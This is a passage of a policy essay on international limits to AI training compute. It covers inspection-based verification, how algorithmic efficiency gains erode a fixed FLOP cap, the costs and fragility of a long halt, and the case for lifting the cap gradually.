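In the first row, with $H$ at 100, the rule recommends loosening immediately, even though the party still has a 20 percent chance of being a cheat, because inspectors that weak would learn too little in a quarter to justify its cost. A 20 percent risk may still be too high, and governments that think so should spend the money on better detection.

If detection is impossible, $q$ is zero and the probability stays at 20 percent forever, because inspectors would find nothing whether a party was honest or cheating. Governments might still hold the limit to give safety researchers more time, but they could not cite a clean record as a reason to lift it. Nor would a clean record reduce suspicion about the kinds of project that inspectors could never find.

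The calculation also assumes that any violation began on the first day and that honest parties never set off an alarm. A country that starts cheating in the third year has been hiding it for only a short time, so its earlier good conduct is weak evidence of what it is doing now. Secret projects may also become harder to find as algorithms improve, because they would need fewer chips each year. Finding no violation in the fifth year would then be weaker evidence of compliance than finding none in the first.

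### Why a fixed compute cap weakens with age

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic progress makes training about six times as efficient each year. If $g$ is the yearly improvement, a model trained at the cap will match one that originally took 100 times as much compute after

$$t = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln g}$$

years. With $g = 6$, this is about 2.6 years. A cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP would then permit what took $10^{26}$ at the start. The threefold improvement that Barnett cites would take 4.2 years. If a halt slowed progress to a fifth of the sixfold rate, efficiency would improve by about 43 percent a year and the same change would take about 13 years.

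At Ho and colleagues' rate, the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues would lose most of its effect before the first three-yearly review. Within Finke's five years, developers would get nearly 7,800 times as much from each operation. Leaving the cap unchanged therefore loosens the restriction, even without a vote.

Members could compensate by lowering the cap, but not for long. To keep permitted capability constant for five years, they would have to cut a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP to about $1.3 \times 10^{20}$. A single H100 running at 40 percent of full speed can perform that many operations in less than four days, and inspectors could not find every H100.

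Kaplan, an insider, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. This fits the modest compute used for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A cap on training runs therefore limits compute, which has contributed less to recent progress than algorithms have.

But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test their ideas, so limiting experiments could slow algorithmic progress. This is the best reason to think a halt could bring the rate well below sixfold. Lifland favours capping the compute that companies use for AI research, which would limit experiments more directly than a cap on each finished model.

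Nobody has measured what the rate would be under a halt. Ho and colleagues' estimate comes from years when companies were buying chips rapidly and could experiment freely. Some of the gains also appear only in very large models, which a cap would forbid. On the other hand, AI agents may find improvements faster than people did. Because the rate is so uncertain, members should test the best model trained under the cap at least once a year and adjust the limit based on the results. Step 3 of the example ladder does this by moving to a halt when a model trained at $10^{25}$ FLOP matches the best earlier one. If that earlier model took $10^{26}$ FLOP, the halt would begin after about 15 months at the sixfold rate.

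### The cost of holding on, and the jump at the end

People may die of diseases that a better model would have helped to cure. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of one that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In his November essay, he called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". Semafor argues that existing models could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today. That means a two-year pause would sacrifice fairly little, but the argument is less convincing for a halt of several decades, because people would eventually run out of easy uses for the existing models.

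Compliance also tends to erode. Governments change, the original alarm fades, and countries outside the agreement catch up. If a major party had a 10 percent chance of leaving each year, the agreement would have a 59 percent chance of lasting five years but only a 12 percent chance of lasting 20. For an even chance of lasting 20 years, the yearly risk would have to be about 3.4 percent. Members can also neglect their duties without leaving. By September 2025, only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted climate plans due that February, according to Finke.

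Christiano warns that if companies build powerful models and then hold them back, the models or the methods behind them could well leak or be stolen, because the companies' security is weak. This risk is small for a delay of 14 days but grows as the delay gets longer. A restriction meant to last years should therefore stop developers from training the more dangerous models, not just from releasing them.

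A restriction may be most dangerous when it ends. Suppose training runs have been capped at $10^{24}$ FLOP for years, but the world still has enough chips for a run of $10^{27}$. If members lift the cap in one day, the next generation of models can use 1,000 times as much compute as the last. Developers would also try, at about the same time, all the ideas they had been unable to test at scale. Safety researchers would have studied only the smaller models, and the companies would be racing again.

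The usual reply is to raise the cap gradually, and Finke also envisions a series of increases. Doubling the cap every six months would raise it 1,000-fold in ten steps over five years. Algorithms would keep improving, so each step would increase effective compute nearly fivefold at the sixfold rate, or about 2.4-fold at a fifth of that rate. Testers could examine each generation before the next increase, and members could stop the increases if the testers found something alarming.

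Raising the limits in small steps also has drawbacks. Inspectors would have to keep working for another five years, and each increase would make it easier to pass off forbidden work as permitted work. Developers would know the schedule and prepare for it, although they would gain less by stockpiling chips for a small increase than for the end of all limits.

A gradual release can also begin sooner. In the example with a 20 percent chance of detection per quarter and $H$ at 100, members would wait seven clean quarters before lifting the whole restriction. If the first few increases bring half the benefits but only a quarter of the danger, $c$ is 0.5 and $H$ is 25. The limit can then start to rise after four clean quarters, when the probability of cheating is below 10 percent.
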